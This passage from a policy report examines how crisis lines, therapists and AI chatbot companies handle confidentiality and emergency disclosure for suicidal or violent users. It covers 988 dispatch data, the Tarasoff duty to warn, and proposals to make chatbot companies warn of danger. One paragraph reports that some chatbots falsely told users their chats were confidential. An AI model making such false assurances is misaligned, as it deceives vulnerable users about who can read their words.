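Under this article, Dana would have a right to an explanation if the platform hid her post, but not if it sent officers to her home, because the drafters were thinking about censorship. The GDPR fills some of the gap. It requires a company to describe in general terms how it uses personal data and usually to give people a copy of their own data if they ask, but Dana would have to know there was something to ask about.

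The arguable case is common on Meta's platforms, because Meta allows people to write about their own suicidal feelings but tries not to recommend these posts to others. The act counts demotion as a restriction, but Meta could argue that it owes no explanation because a permitted post breaks no term. The act defines terms and conditions as all the clauses that govern the relationship with the user, whatever the company calls them. If Meta's standards for recommendations are among those clauses, Dana should get a statement. Including them seems the better reading, since otherwise a company could avoid the duty by moving a rule to a page with a different title.

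Extending Article 17 word for word to supportive interventions would be a mistake, because a citation of contractual grounds would seem cold under a post about wanting to die. But the facts the article requires would be useful to Dana in plainer language: what the company did, whether software picked out her post, and how to correct a misunderstanding.

### Why platforms publish rules and keep detectors secret

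Platforms publish their content rules so that users can follow them and challenge decisions. They usually withhold thresholds, lists of phrases and the weight of each signal, because spammers and other abusers would use these to avoid detection. The Digital Services Act largely allows this. It requires larger platforms to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and error rate, but doesn't require them to publish details that would help people evade it.

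This division suits spam better than distress. A spammer can read the rule and stop, but Meta permits Dana's post, so she has no rule to obey. She needs to know the procedure, including who may read the post and what would make them call the police. The reason for secrecy also changes, because a spammer who evades the software harms other people, while a suicidal person who evades it may lose a chance of help or avoid an unwanted visit from the police. This report later discusses the evidence on how often people disguise what they write for such reasons.

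Facebook disclosed part of its method in 2018, when Card named the main kinds of signal, including friends' comments and the hour of posting, but did not give the threshold or the weights. Users could learn from this roughly what the company examined, which is about as much as most of them would want to know.

The Digital Services Act's duty to report error rates may not apply to permitted posts about suicidal feelings, since it concerns the detection of illegal or rule-breaking content. Meta could still publish the share of its software's flags that reviewers dismiss. It evidently records such decisions, because its engineers trained the classifier on reviewers' decisions that reported posts were harmless.

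## Confidentiality on crisis lines and its exceptions

The helpline number that ChatGPT shows Dana may be for a service that calls the police in self-harm cases. OpenAI has said it doesn't do this itself. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the national crisis line in the United States, requires its counsellors to send emergency services to some callers who refuse them.

988 is a network of more than 200 independently run centres that answer calls, texts and online chats. The federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) funds it, and the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health administers it. The three-digit number replaced a longer one in July 2022, and people have since contacted it 23.3 million times, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

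### What "confidential" means on 988

The 988 Lifeline says on its confidentiality page, updated in August 2026, that it protects callers' data and restricts who may see it, but warns that "confidential" doesn't mean "anonymous". Dana doesn't have to give her name or say where she is, but the counsellor will take notes, and the centre must keep its records for at least three years. The phone and computer systems may also store her general location, her IP address and a recording or transcript.

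The Lifeline may use information that identifies someone who contacts it to investigate a death or a complaint, or to comply with a court order. Centres may use it to arrange further care, and in some states it goes into insurance claims. Otherwise, it may be shared only if the person gives informed consent, the law requires it, or there is an "imminent risk of harm" to them or someone else.

The page explains records clearly but says little about that last exception. It doesn't mention the police, or explain that help may arrive after Dana has refused it. She could work this out from a separate answer, 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*, which mentions the police and says that over half of dispatches have the caller's consent. The confidentiality page also gives her a right to ask the counsellor not to share her personal information, but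 it doesn't explain what happens to that request if the counsellor thinks she is about to die. Presumably the exception overrides it.

### How a counsellor decides to send help

If Dana rings, 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires the counsellor to ask whether she has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether she has done anything to harm herself today. The Lifeline's supplemental guide, which defines the policy's terms, recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text or chat. If she has had such thoughts, the counsellor assesses her desire to die, her intent, her capability of acting on it and her "buffers", meaning anything in her life that might hold her back.

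The counsellor then judges whether she is at imminent risk, which means that without urgent action she is likely to kill or seriously harm herself "in the very near future". Desire, intent and capability together can justify that conclusion, but the guide doesn't define the period in hours. Drapeau (2024), who was Vibrant's director of research, acknowledged in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* that counsellors may assess the same situation differently. Drapeau also cited evidence that suicide risk can change from one minute to the next, which makes any prediction about the next few hours unreliable.

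Even when the risk is imminent, the counsellor must first encourage Dana to help secure her own safety and look for the least invasive step that would work. That might be a safety plan, a relative who stays with her, or a visit from a mobile mental health crisis team. If she has a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document recording how she wants to be treated in a crisis, the counsellor should take it into account.

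If none of this is enough, the counsellor tries to get her agreement to an emergency response. Under the guide, her agreement is voluntary only if she gives it "without coercion". If she remains unwilling or unable to make herself safe, or an attempt is already in progress, the counsellor must request emergency services with or without her consent. The Lifeline calls this an involuntary emergency service intervention and describes it as a last resort. The *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) contained the same rule.

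A supervisor must be available at all hours and ideally approves a dispatch request before the counsellor makes it. A supervisor must also review every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, and the centre must check that the responders reached the caller.

Anyone can read the questions 988 counsellors ask and the four things they assess, but chatbot companies publish nothing this detailed about how they decide to call the police.

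### What the caller learns about a dispatch

Neither the policy nor the guide requires the counsellor to tell Dana that emergency services are on their way. They don't require a warning at the start of the call that this could happen, or an explanation afterwards. The supervisor's review form has a box for trying to obtain consent but none for telling the caller.

Dana may guess, because a counsellor who asks for her agreement reveals that they are considering sending emergency services. But if she says no and the conversation continues, she could reasonably think she has settled the matter. Typically, the counsellor stays on the line while a colleague phones 911, the American emergency number.

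In practice, each centre decides what to tell callers. In *The 2023 CrisisCrowd Crisis Counselor Survey* (Fichter, 2024), 47 counsellors from 20 American suicide prevention centres described their work. Counsellors at seven 988 centres reported telling callers about a dispatch without consent in all or many cases, while counsellors at three others said their centres didn't always do so. At two 988 centres, counsellors disagreed about their own centre's practice. Fichter recruited participants through social media and LinkedIn, and warns against generalising from their answers to all counsellors. Even in this small sample, though, practice evidently varied, so callers can't know from the number alone what to expect.

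One counsellor had not told callers about emergency dispatches for fear that they would hang up. Others who had told callers described mixed reactions, including fear, anger and hanging up. Some callers became very upset, especially those who were disabled, were people of color or had had a traumatic encounter with the police.

Not telling callers that responders are coming can also be risky. One counsellor, whose centre had this policy, reported that a caller died by suicide when the responders arrived, and blamed the policy. This is a single anonymous account, and nobody can know whether a warning would have saved the caller.

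Another counsellor told Fichter about new training in 2023, in which Vibrant asked counsellors to generally tell callers when they had called 911, unless doing so seemed likely to increase the danger. This was meant to let callers prepare for the police. Other counsellors hadn't seen the training, and the Lifeline revised its safety policy the following year without adding such a rule. Vibrant's default also suits chatbot companies. A second box on the review form, for recording whether the counsellor told the caller and, if not, why, would let supervisors check that counsellors follow the default.

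### How often 988 sends help without consent

The best published figures are Drapeau's. They come from centres that reported their dispatches between 2019 and 2023, mostly before the switch to the 988 number. One group consists of local centres, and the other consists of national back-up centres. The totals and the shares in the last two rows follow from Drapeau's counts:

| | Local centres | Back-up centres | Total |
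|---|---|---|---|
| **Calls answered** | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 | 3,123,901 |
| **Emergency services sent** | 38,759 | 19,457 | 58,216 |
| **With consent** | 16,779 | 10,125 | 26,904 |
| **Without consent** | 16,402 | 7,281 | 23,683 |
| **Person not found, consent unclear** | 5,578 | 2,051 | 7,629 |
| **Consent as a share of all dispatches** | 43% | 52% | 46% |
| **Consent as a share of dispatches where it is known** | 51% | 58% | 53% |

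Emergency services went out on 1.9% of calls, which supports the Lifeline's public figure of less than 2%. Between 0.8% and 1.0% of calls led to a dispatch without the caller's consent, depending on how many of the people responders couldn't find had refused. The data support the Lifeline's claim that over half of dispatches have the caller's consent only if one leaves out the people responders couldn't find, many of whom may have hung up to avoid being found.

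Even a 1% share involves many people. KFF counted 15.8 million calls to 988. If the older rates held, counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's consent in roughly 120,000 to 160,000 of them.

The averages also hide large differences between centres. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Some of the gap may reflect differences in who called, but Drapeau also mentions differences in how centres define imminent risk and in their access to mobile crisis teams. Other weaknesses in the data are that reporting was partly voluntary, the number of local centres taking part fell from 92 to 20, and centres recorded cases inconsistently.

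People are more likely to get an unwanted visit when someone else reports them. Between April and September 2021, centres recorded 1,316 dispatches without consent and 744 with it in cases where a third party had contacted the line. The person at risk may never have spoken to the line, so a notice at the start of a call wouldn't reach them. The guide suggests a three-way call with them, which would at least tell them that somebody is worried.

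Publishing these figures may reassure more people than it frightens. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, according to Drapeau, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reported around one in five for the same survey. Both figures are far higher than the share of calls that lead to a police visit. "We haven't been this transparent in the past," Drapeau told CBS News.

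### Trans Lifeline's case against 988

Trans Lifeline, a crisis line for transgender people, sends emergency services only with consent and wants 988 to adopt the same policy. Its report *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty et al., 2024) draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises. About 70% of survey respondents thought hotlines should always be open about their use of emergency responses, and a similar share thought hotlines should always tell callers about a dispatch. Of the 75 respondents who were unlikely to contact a hotline again, 66 said one reason was that they didn't want to deal with emergency responders.

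Half of these people were transgender and nearly three-quarters had a non-physical disability, so they don't represent 988's callers as a whole. Trans Lifeline also helped to fund the research and was testing a practice it already opposed. For these reasons, the percentages can't show how many callers 988 deters. The interviews are more useful because they show how the possibility of a dispatch affects a conversation. One participant described the safety questions as a gate to pass before getting help. Another wanted hotlines to be upfront about their policies so that "if you want to or need to lie, you can".

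That remark supports the fear that disclosure leads people to conceal their distress. But the speaker already knew enough to be wary, and the Lifeline's silence at the start of a call hadn't made them trust it. The experiments on candour discussed later are better evidence of which effect is larger.

Trans Lifeline also counts an intervention as non-consensual when someone may have been pressured into agreeing, not only when they refused. If a counsellor tells Dana that the police will come whatever she says, and she then agrees, Trans Lifeline would count the dispatch as non-consensual. 988 should too, since its own guide doesn't treat coerced agreement as consent. But the counsellor who applied the pressure may also record the outcome, so some of the dispatches listed as "voluntary" in the table may have been coerced.

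Leigh and colleagues argue that 988 sends help far more often than it admits. They cite a 2022 study of crisis lines in which states reported that an average of 3.6% of calls led to a law enforcement dispatch, with a maximum of 17.3%. The median state reported 2.0%, so a few states with high figures pulled up the average. The study is weak evidence for their claim because it included lines outside the 988 network.

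Their claim about secrecy is better supported. They filed public records requests with SAMHSA in 2022 and 2023, and got a partial reply in July 2024 that contained nothing about emergency interventions. Of the hotlines connected to 988 that they asked for data, only the Trevor Project, which supports LGBTQ+ young people, completed their form. Mad in America, a webzine critical of psychiatry, had also asked Vibrant and SAMHSA for the data behind the 2% estimate, and both refused. Drapeau's paper later supplied some of the missing data, but it doesn't give a total for the whole network or describe what happened to people after the police arrived.

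### Finding a caller who hasn't given an address

A counsellor who wants to send help to Dana needs to know where she is. The US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026) reported that 988 generally routes calls by the caller's approximate location and texts by area code. SAMHSA plans to switch texts to approximate location by April 2027. Routing by approximate location directs Dana to a nearby centre but doesn't show the counsellor her address. In what SAMHSA calls rare situations, the counsellor can ask a 911 dispatcher to trace her location more precisely.

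Callers can easily miss this distinction. On its confidentiality page, the Lifeline tells them that they don't have to reveal where they are and that it collects their general location to route calls. It doesn't tell them there that a counsellor can ask 911 to find them. Leigh and colleagues also found no warning to chat users that someone might trace them through their IP address. One person they interviewed had wondered whether operators could find people who didn't give a location, but was afraid to ask because the question would seem incriminating. An offer to explain the rules on request is therefore least useful to callers who fear being found.

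One of Fichter's respondents said counsellors are supposed to answer honestly if a caller asks about the police. It would be better to tell callers without their having to ask. A recording played while they wait could include this warning, which takes a few seconds to read aloud: "If we think your life is in immediate danger, we may ask 911 to find you and send help, even if you say no."

### The Lifeline's reply on the police

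In *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention …* (2024), the 988 Lifeline responds to its critics and accepts much of their criticism. It says that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous, and that it harms some communities disproportionately. It also concedes that an involuntary intervention can cause shame, leave people with hospital bills and deter them from seeking help again, and it refers to the "questionable efficacy" of sending law enforcement to prevent suicide.

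It still defends acting without consent, for three reasons. People thinking about suicide are usually ambivalent, and someone who calls a suicide prevention line appears to be ambivalent too. Distress can narrow their thinking so that they can't see other ways to reduce their pain. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgement further.

These are good reasons to doubt that a refusal made in the middle of a crisis reflects what the person would want the next day, but they don't justify hiding the decision to send help. Someone whose thinking has narrowed can still be told that an ambulance is coming, and an ambivalent person may prefer to go outside and meet it. A specific danger that the caller will act before help arrives could justify silence, but the Lifeline doesn't discuss that in this reply.

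The argument from ambivalence also applies less well to chatbots. People who call 988 choose to contact a service with a known purpose. Dana wanted help with a letter about her lease, so a company would need a different argument to justify sending officers to her home.

### Lines that promise not to send help without consent

In an earlier article, the scholar Emily Krebs told Mad in America that Trans Lifeline, BlackLine and Samaritans NYC had all ended non-consensual interventions. Samaritans NYC shares a name with the British charity behind Radar, but callers in the United Kingdom shouldn't assume its policy covers them. In Fichter's survey, three counsellors at a suicide prevention line outside the 988 network also described a policy of never sending responders without consent.

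A line with this policy can explain its limits in a sentence, and callers don't have to trust a stranger's judgement of what counts as imminent. Krebs accepted that some callers may die as a result, but believed the policy would save more lives because many more people would call without fear. That is possible, but the article gives no figures, and death rates would be hard to compare between lines because their callers differ.

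Drapeau's review of older research explains why 988 does sometimes send emergency services without a caller's consent. In 2003 and 2004, researchers monitoring calls to American crisis centres recorded 33 in which a suicide attempt was under way. The centres sent emergency services in only six. In eight the caller changed their mind, and in ten the helper started no rescue. Concern about this weak response led to the Lifeline's rules on imminent risk. In a later study of eight Lifeline centres, 30% of callers with an attempt in progress agreed to emergency services, and the centres sent them without the caller's collaboration in a further 48% of cases. A line that never overrides a refusal would have to let many of the callers in that 48% decide for themselves.

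The choice may be clearer if callers know about it before they dial. Someone who fears the police most could then choose Trans Lifeline or a similar service, and someone who wants to be stopped could choose 988. But 988 requires all its centres to follow its policy, and Leigh and colleagues point out that lines outside the network can't receive 988 funding. This makes it harder for the alternatives to grow.

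### Crisis Text Line and consent in the small print

Crisis lines may also share what people write for reasons other than emergencies. Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit that supports people by text message, shared conversation data with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that used it to develop software meant to make customer service staff sound more human and empathetic. Loris.ai's founder had also run Crisis Text Line.

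Leigh and colleagues, whose account is critical, write that a whistleblower exposed the arrangement in 2021. Crisis Text Line replied that it had full consent because all users had agreed to its terms and privacy policy. After public criticism, it announced in 2022 that it had stopped sharing the data and ended its relationship with Loris.

Crisis Text Line may have been right about the contract, but someone texting about suicide can't be expected to study terms of service, and few people would guess that a crisis line's messages might help to train a sales or support team. A sentence in the terms doesn't inform users who haven't read it and have no reason to look for it. The organisation backed down quickly once people knew about the arrangement, which suggests that it couldn't defend it.

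988's online chat, as Leigh and colleagues described it in 2024, used a similar procedure. Before chatting, users ticked a box to accept terms they didn't have to open. In those terms, Vibrant reserved the right to give personal information to the authorities "at our sole discretion". The terms didn't describe the conditions for an emergency response or mention that it could happen without consent.

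US law gives callers little protection against this. Leigh and colleagues note that health privacy rules often don't cover what callers tell hotline workers, because many of those workers aren't health professionals. They also note that no federal law explicitly stops a hotline from selling the data. Therapists' legal duties, covered in the next section, are much stricter.

An operator could cheaply test whether people learn anything from its terms by asking a sample of volunteers, just after they tick the box to accept, who might receive what they are about to write. If most of them can't name the police or an outside company, the operator needs to name those recipients on the screen where people start typing.

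## The therapist's duty to warn, and telling patients about it in advance

A psychologist has to discuss the exceptions to confidentiality with the patient, normally at the first session, while a crisis line can leave them in terms of service that callers never open. One of those exceptions, the duty to protect people whom a patient threatens, arose from a killing in Berkeley, California, in 1969.

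### The Tarasoff case

The California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) before any trial, so the facts here are those the victim's parents alleged. Prosenjit Poddar was a voluntary outpatient at a university hospital. In August 1969 he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should be in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police asking for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then asked the police to return Moore's letter and ordered staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no steps to confine Poddar. Nobody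 warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her on 27 October, shortly after her return.

The parents sued, and the trial court dismissed the case. The Supreme Court revived their claim against the therapists. It held that if a therapist concludes, or should conclude by the standards of his profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, he must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. Moore had told the police, so the court evidently thought this might not be enough.

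The university and the American Psychiatric Association predicted that such a duty would keep violent people away from therapy and hamper the treatment of others. In a footnote, the majority called this prediction dubious, noting that a psychiatrist's lawyers had apparently been wrong to forecast similar damage in an earlier case about compelled disclosure. Moreover, since 1965 a California statute had removed the legal privilege from what a patient says in therapy when disclosure is necessary to prevent danger. The majority refused to assume that therapy with potentially violent patients works only if the patients don't know about this exception, or if the therapist promises never to reveal a threat.

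An operator that keeps quiet about distress monitoring so that users will go on confiding assumes that they would confide less if they knew. The court refused to make that assumption about patients. It had seen no proof that informed patients confide less freely than uninformed ones, but it also had no evidence that they confide as freely.

The majority also limited the duty. It reasoned that patients often voice threats in therapy but rarely carry them out, so therapists should not routinely reveal them. When therapists have to disclose a threat, they should do it discreetly and protect the patient's privacy as far as they can.

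Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because Moore had actually predicted the killing. He wrote that holding therapists liable for predictions they should have made but did not would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Justice Clark, joined by one colleague, dissented and expected the ruling to increase violence. He argued that some people who needed treatment would avoid it, others would hold back in therapy, and a warning would destroy the trust of patients who had spoken openly. Far more patients make threats than act on them, he argued, and treatment would suffer for all who make them. Clark also expected therapists to protect themselves by committing harmless patients to hospital.

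His best evidence was about prediction. Psychiatrists had judged 989 people too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital, but a US Supreme Court decision led to their transfer to such hospitals anyway. Over the next year, only seven did or threatened anything serious enough to justify sending them back. More than half had agreed to stay on as voluntary patients, so hospital care may have prevented some violence, but the psychiatrists still predicted poorly. His evidence on candour was weaker. In a survey published in 1962, five out of seven people said they would be less open with a psychiatrist who gave no assurance of confidentiality, but the survey measured only what people expected to do. A study of homicide rates, discussed later, was an attempt to test his forecast of more violence.

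Poddar's case offers some support to both sides. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) reports that he broke off contact with his therapist two months before the killing, around the time the police detained him. Moore may have lost his patient by involving the police, as Clark would have feared. But once Moore could no longer monitor Poddar, Tarasoff needed a warning even more.

### How the duty differs between states

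California put the duty into a statute in 1985. Other states copied, changed or rejected it, and researchers disagree about how many states did each. Johnson and colleagues compared Herbert and Young's *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* (2002) with a later review by Griffin Edwards. The most recent count is in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) by Lior, a law professor at Drexel University.

| Survey | States that require therapists to act | States that permit it | States with no rule |
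|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and Young | 27 | 9 | 13 |
| Edwards | 33 | 11 | 6 |
| Lior | 29 | 17 | 4 |

Part of the disagreement is over states whose courts have said they would impose the duty in a suitable case but haven't yet had one. Edwards counted Alabama and Georgia as having a duty on that basis, but Herbert and Young didn't. Johnson and colleagues place North Carolina among the states whose courts indicate a duty, while the insurer Coverys lists it as one of four states with none.

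A therapist in New Jersey may have to warn a person whom a patient has threatened, whereas one in New York may choose whether to do so. Where there is no rule, the patient could sue the therapist for giving a warning, or the victim could sue for not receiving one. Soulier, Maislen and Beck's *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (2010) mentions a psychiatrist who gave a warning and was found liable by a court for breach of confidentiality.

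States also differ on what triggers the duty. Most require an identifiable victim and an imminent threat, but a few require only a serious threat. Commentators have taken "imminent" to mean anything from a few days to several months.

In a survey of psychologists cited by Johnson and colleagues, 76% chose an incorrect description of their own state's law, although only 10% had said they were unsure of their duties. Many thought the duty was broader than it was, including 41% who believed they should warn the victim and the police even when it seemed unlikely or uncertain that the patient would carry out the threat. A therapist can therefore give a patient a clear, sincere explanation of the limits of confidentiality that is wrong. A chatbot company has an advantage because its lawyers have to get only one notice right, rather than thousands of separate explanations.

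Courts have been more lenient with therapists than Clark feared. Soulier and colleagues examined 70 appeals decided between 1985 and 2006. Therapists won 46, plaintiffs won six, and 17 went back to the lower courts. These figures leave out settled cases, which may be the ones with the facts most damaging to the therapist.

### When the patient is the one in danger

The Tarasoff duty protects people other than the patient. If Dana tells her therapist that she wants to die, there is no unsuspecting victim to warn, and he already owes her a duty of care because she is his patient. He can often meet that duty with her cooperation, by making a safety plan, seeing her more often or ringing her sister while she is in the room.

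Some state laws allow therapists to disclose confidential information without the patient's consent but don't require it. Connecticut permits disclosure when there is a risk of imminent injury to the patient or to others. A licensing law in the *Minnesota Statutes* (2024) allows practitioners to disclose confidences in good faith to prevent a suicide, and protects them from liability if they decide not to. A New York Assembly bill, *NY A00994* (2025), would instead impose a duty to protect that also covers serious, imminent threats of self-harm, though a therapist could respond by changing the treatment or starting hospital admission. The bill was in committee in January 2026.

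The federal health privacy rules treat both kinds of danger alike. Under 45 CFR 164.512(j), a health provider may disclose a patient's information without consent if it believes in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to the health or safety of a person or the public. The information must go to someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, which can include the person threatened. The disclosure must also comply with other applicable law and professional ethics. The rule permits disclosure but does not require it, so any duty to warn has to come from state law.

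"A person" includes the patient, so Dana's therapist could use this exception to call her sister. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers disclosure to a government body. The health rule suits suicide risk better because a relative may be able to help more than a police officer, and with less risk. But it applies to health providers, insurers and firms that handle data for them, and a company that offers a general chatbot to the public usually isn't any of these.

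### What patients hear at the first session

Standard 4.02 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010) requires psychologists to discuss with their patients the relevant limits of confidentiality and the foreseeable uses of the information collected. They must do so at the outset, unless that isn't feasible or would be clinically unwise, and again if circumstances call for it. Psychologists who work online must also explain the privacy risks. Standard 4.05 allows a psychologist to disclose information without consent where the law requires it, or where the law permits it for a purpose such as protecting the patient or someone else from harm.

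The association's draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) is more detailed. Psychologists would have to explain who will have access to the information, use language patients can reasonably understand, and give them enough opportunity to ask questions. They would also have to update patients when something relevant changes. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported in August that a task force was still revising the draft after comments from 66 groups.

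These codes specify what the conversation covers and leave the wording to the clinician. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, a 2026 editorial in a psychiatry and law journal, mentions suicidal and homicidal intent among the exceptions to confidentiality that therapists explain. Dana's therapist might say: "What you tell me stays between us, with a few exceptions. If I think you're about to kill yourself or seriously hurt someone, I may have to tell a person who can help prevent it. I'd try to talk to you first."

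Dana learns from this that there are exceptions and roughly what may happen if one applies. She doesn't learn how strong or immediate her intent would have to be, because the therapist will judge that from everything else he knows about her. But she can ask him whether it is safe to admit that she sometimes hopes not to wake up, and he can tell her that he wouldn't normally call anyone over a thought like that. She couldn't get that reassurance from a web page with the same list of exceptions.

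Therapists should tell patients in advance that they may respond to a threat in ways other than warning someone. Johnson and colleagues cite data from San Francisco suggesting that many therapists there responded to threats by having the patient committed to hospital. A patient told only that her therapist might warn someone would not have expected that.

Vague wording can also silence people who pose no danger. PLUS's *Tarasoff, Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder, and the Duty to Warn* (2026), an article by a malpractice defence lawyer, gives the example of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which about one adult in 40 has or will develop. Some people with OCD can't stop imagining stabbing their partner. The thought horrifies them, and they are no more prone to violence than anyone else. A man with these thoughts who hears that his therapist must act on "danger to others" could easily decide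 never to mention them. The therapist could prevent this by adding that unwanted violent thoughts are common and that describing them is not a threat.

Neither the Tarasoff ruling nor standard 4.02 expressly requires a therapist to tell the patient when he decides to warn somebody. Johnson and colleagues think he generally should tell the patient before giving the warning. He would say that he is considering a warning, discuss whether the patient meant the threat and has the means to carry it out, and explain that he will notify the police and the potential victim if the threat is sincere. They accept that this is sometimes impossible, for instance when a patient has cut off all contact.

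They cite a 1982 study to support this advice. Therapists in the study reported that warnings they had discussed with the patient beforehand helped the relationship or made no difference, while warnings they hadn't discussed harmed it. The therapists were judging their own work, and they may have held these discussions with the patients who seemed calmest, so the study can't show that the discussion itself made the difference. Still, it doesn't support the idea that warning someone without telling the patient protects the relationship.

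Patients whose therapists say nothing have a weaker safeguard. The health privacy rules give them the right to request a list of such disclosures, but they would think to ask only if they already suspected one.

### Whether chatbot companies should have the same duty

Lior argues that AI companies should have a duty to protect or warn when they learn that a user is dangerous. Therapists have to break a strict duty of confidentiality to give a warning, but AI companies owe their users much weaker duties, so they would face less of a conflict. Lior suggests that lax digital privacy law, which critics usually treat as a failure, could benefit public safety here.

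In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn, which would begin only when an automated system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case. OpenAI had done both before the Tumbler Ridge killings. Lior also sees reasons to extend the duty to suicide, and discusses a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself after becoming attached to Google's Gemini. His father alleges that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Lior suggests users might need to name an emergency contact, which OpenAI made possible on ChatGPT a few weeks later.

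Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, wondered whether a therapist's obligation to warn would be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist" (quoted in the Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?*, 2026). The resemblance to therapy seems a sounder basis than weak privacy law, but it supports more than Lior wants. If Dana's use of a chatbot is enough like therapy to create a duty to warn, it is presumably also enough like therapy to create a duty of confidentiality.

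Lior acknowledges most of the practical objections. Even clinicians find violence hard to predict, and the people who review flagged chats generally aren't clinicians. Moore could question his patient and consult two psychiatrists, while a reviewer has only a transcript. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are like the general population, more than 22 million of them have OCD or will develop it, and some will type sentences that read like threats.

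Chat reviewers' lack of clinical training also creates a legal problem. The Tarasoff court measured a therapist's judgement against the skill and care that members of the profession ordinarily show. The reviewers have no comparable profession, so a judge would have little basis for deciding what they should have noticed. Mosk's narrower rule would suit companies better, because it creates a duty only when someone has actually concluded that the user is dangerous.

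Scale makes each of these problems worse. The psychologists in the survey of state law reported facing a possible duty to warn about once every two years. OpenAI, whose referral policy is voluntary, reported users to the police more than twice a day in the third quarter of 2026. Lior worries that a broad duty would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, or to stop monitoring so that they never learn anything that triggers the duty, though Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance.

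It can also be unclear whom to warn. Lior writes that Poddar had identified his victim by name, but according to the court's account he hadn't. The court declined to set a fixed rule. It said a therapist needn't always investigate, but sometimes "a moment's reflection" will reveal who the victim is. A company with months of a man's messages about his ex-girlfriend could often identify her just as easily. If a user writes about killing people in general, the company can warn only the police, who may not be prepared to respond. The Berkeley police had a psychologist's letter about Poddar and still let him go. In a survey of officers in Michigan and North Carolina in 1998 and 1999, only 3% knew of the Tarasoff ruling and 24% said their station had a policy on warning potential victims, though those figures are old.

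The most serious objection to Lior's central argument is that weak privacy duties, while making a duty to warn easier to impose, also remove the main restraint on warning too often. A therapist who is unsure whether to warn may be sued by the victim's family for staying silent or by the patient for breaching confidence. Under weak privacy law, an AI company with a duty to warn would have reason to fear only the family's lawsuit, so it would report whenever it was in doubt.

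They also make honest notice harder. "This is confidential, except when I think someone is in danger" informs the patient because it states a rule as well as an exception. Consumer chatbots have no such rule. OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged in July 2025 that the law doesn't protect the confidentiality of conversations with ChatGPT. If a company tells Dana only that it may report threats, she has to guess what else it may do with her words.

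Some chatbots have falsely promised confidentiality. The editorial on AI therapy cites investigations in which chatbots on Character.AI and Meta AI told users that their chats were confidential and alluded to health privacy law. The companies' privacy policies allowed them to use the same chats to train models and to share them with third parties. A user who believed the chatbot would be worse informed than one who had been told nothing, so operators have to stop their products from claiming confidentiality before any other notice can work.

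A company could adopt the therapist's opening explanation without waiting for a court to impose a duty to warn. On the screen where Dana starts typing, it could write, "We keep your chats private. We share them without your permission only if a trained reviewer believes that someone's life is in danger, or if the law requires it." Most companies' policies now reserve much wider discretion to share chats, so they would have to give some of it up before they could truthfully write that.

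A legislature that adopts Lior's duty to warn should therefore also create a duty of confidentiality. Lior already expects companies with a duty to warn to keep their staff from reading chats unless a classifier flags them, which would be a start. If the duty of confidentiality were enforceable, a company that reported a novelist's draft to the police without good grounds might be liable, and Dana could hold the company to its promise of confidentiality.

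## Workplace monitoring law and the EU rules on emotion recognition

Dana can look for another therapist if she dislikes her current one's rules on confidentiality, and she can close ChatGPT whenever she likes, but she can't refuse her employer's software so easily. An employee who objects to monitoring risks her job, so her agreement is poor evidence of what she wants. Employment law therefore usually starts by requiring employers to give staff notice before monitoring begins. EU legislators have decided that even clear notice isn't enough for some kinds of emotion monitoring at work.

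### Prior notice at work

The leading European case concerned Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest whose employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. It confronted him with a transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée and dismissed him for breaking its rule against personal use of its equipment. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

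In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect Bărbulescu's private life and correspondence. Among other failings, the Romanian courts hadn't established whether his employer had told him in advance that it might monitor his messages. He knew that his employer banned private use of its computers, but that didn't mean he knew it might read what he wrote.

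Soon after the judgment, Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, listed the issues the court had identified (Woods, 2017). The first is whether the employee had clear advance notice. The others are how intrusive the monitoring was, what justified it, whether a less intrusive method existed, what it led to for the employee, and whether there were adequate safeguards. On intrusiveness, the court distinguished between monitoring the flow of messages and reading their content. A distress classifier has to read the content, so under this test an employer would need to give notice and have a good reason for using one.

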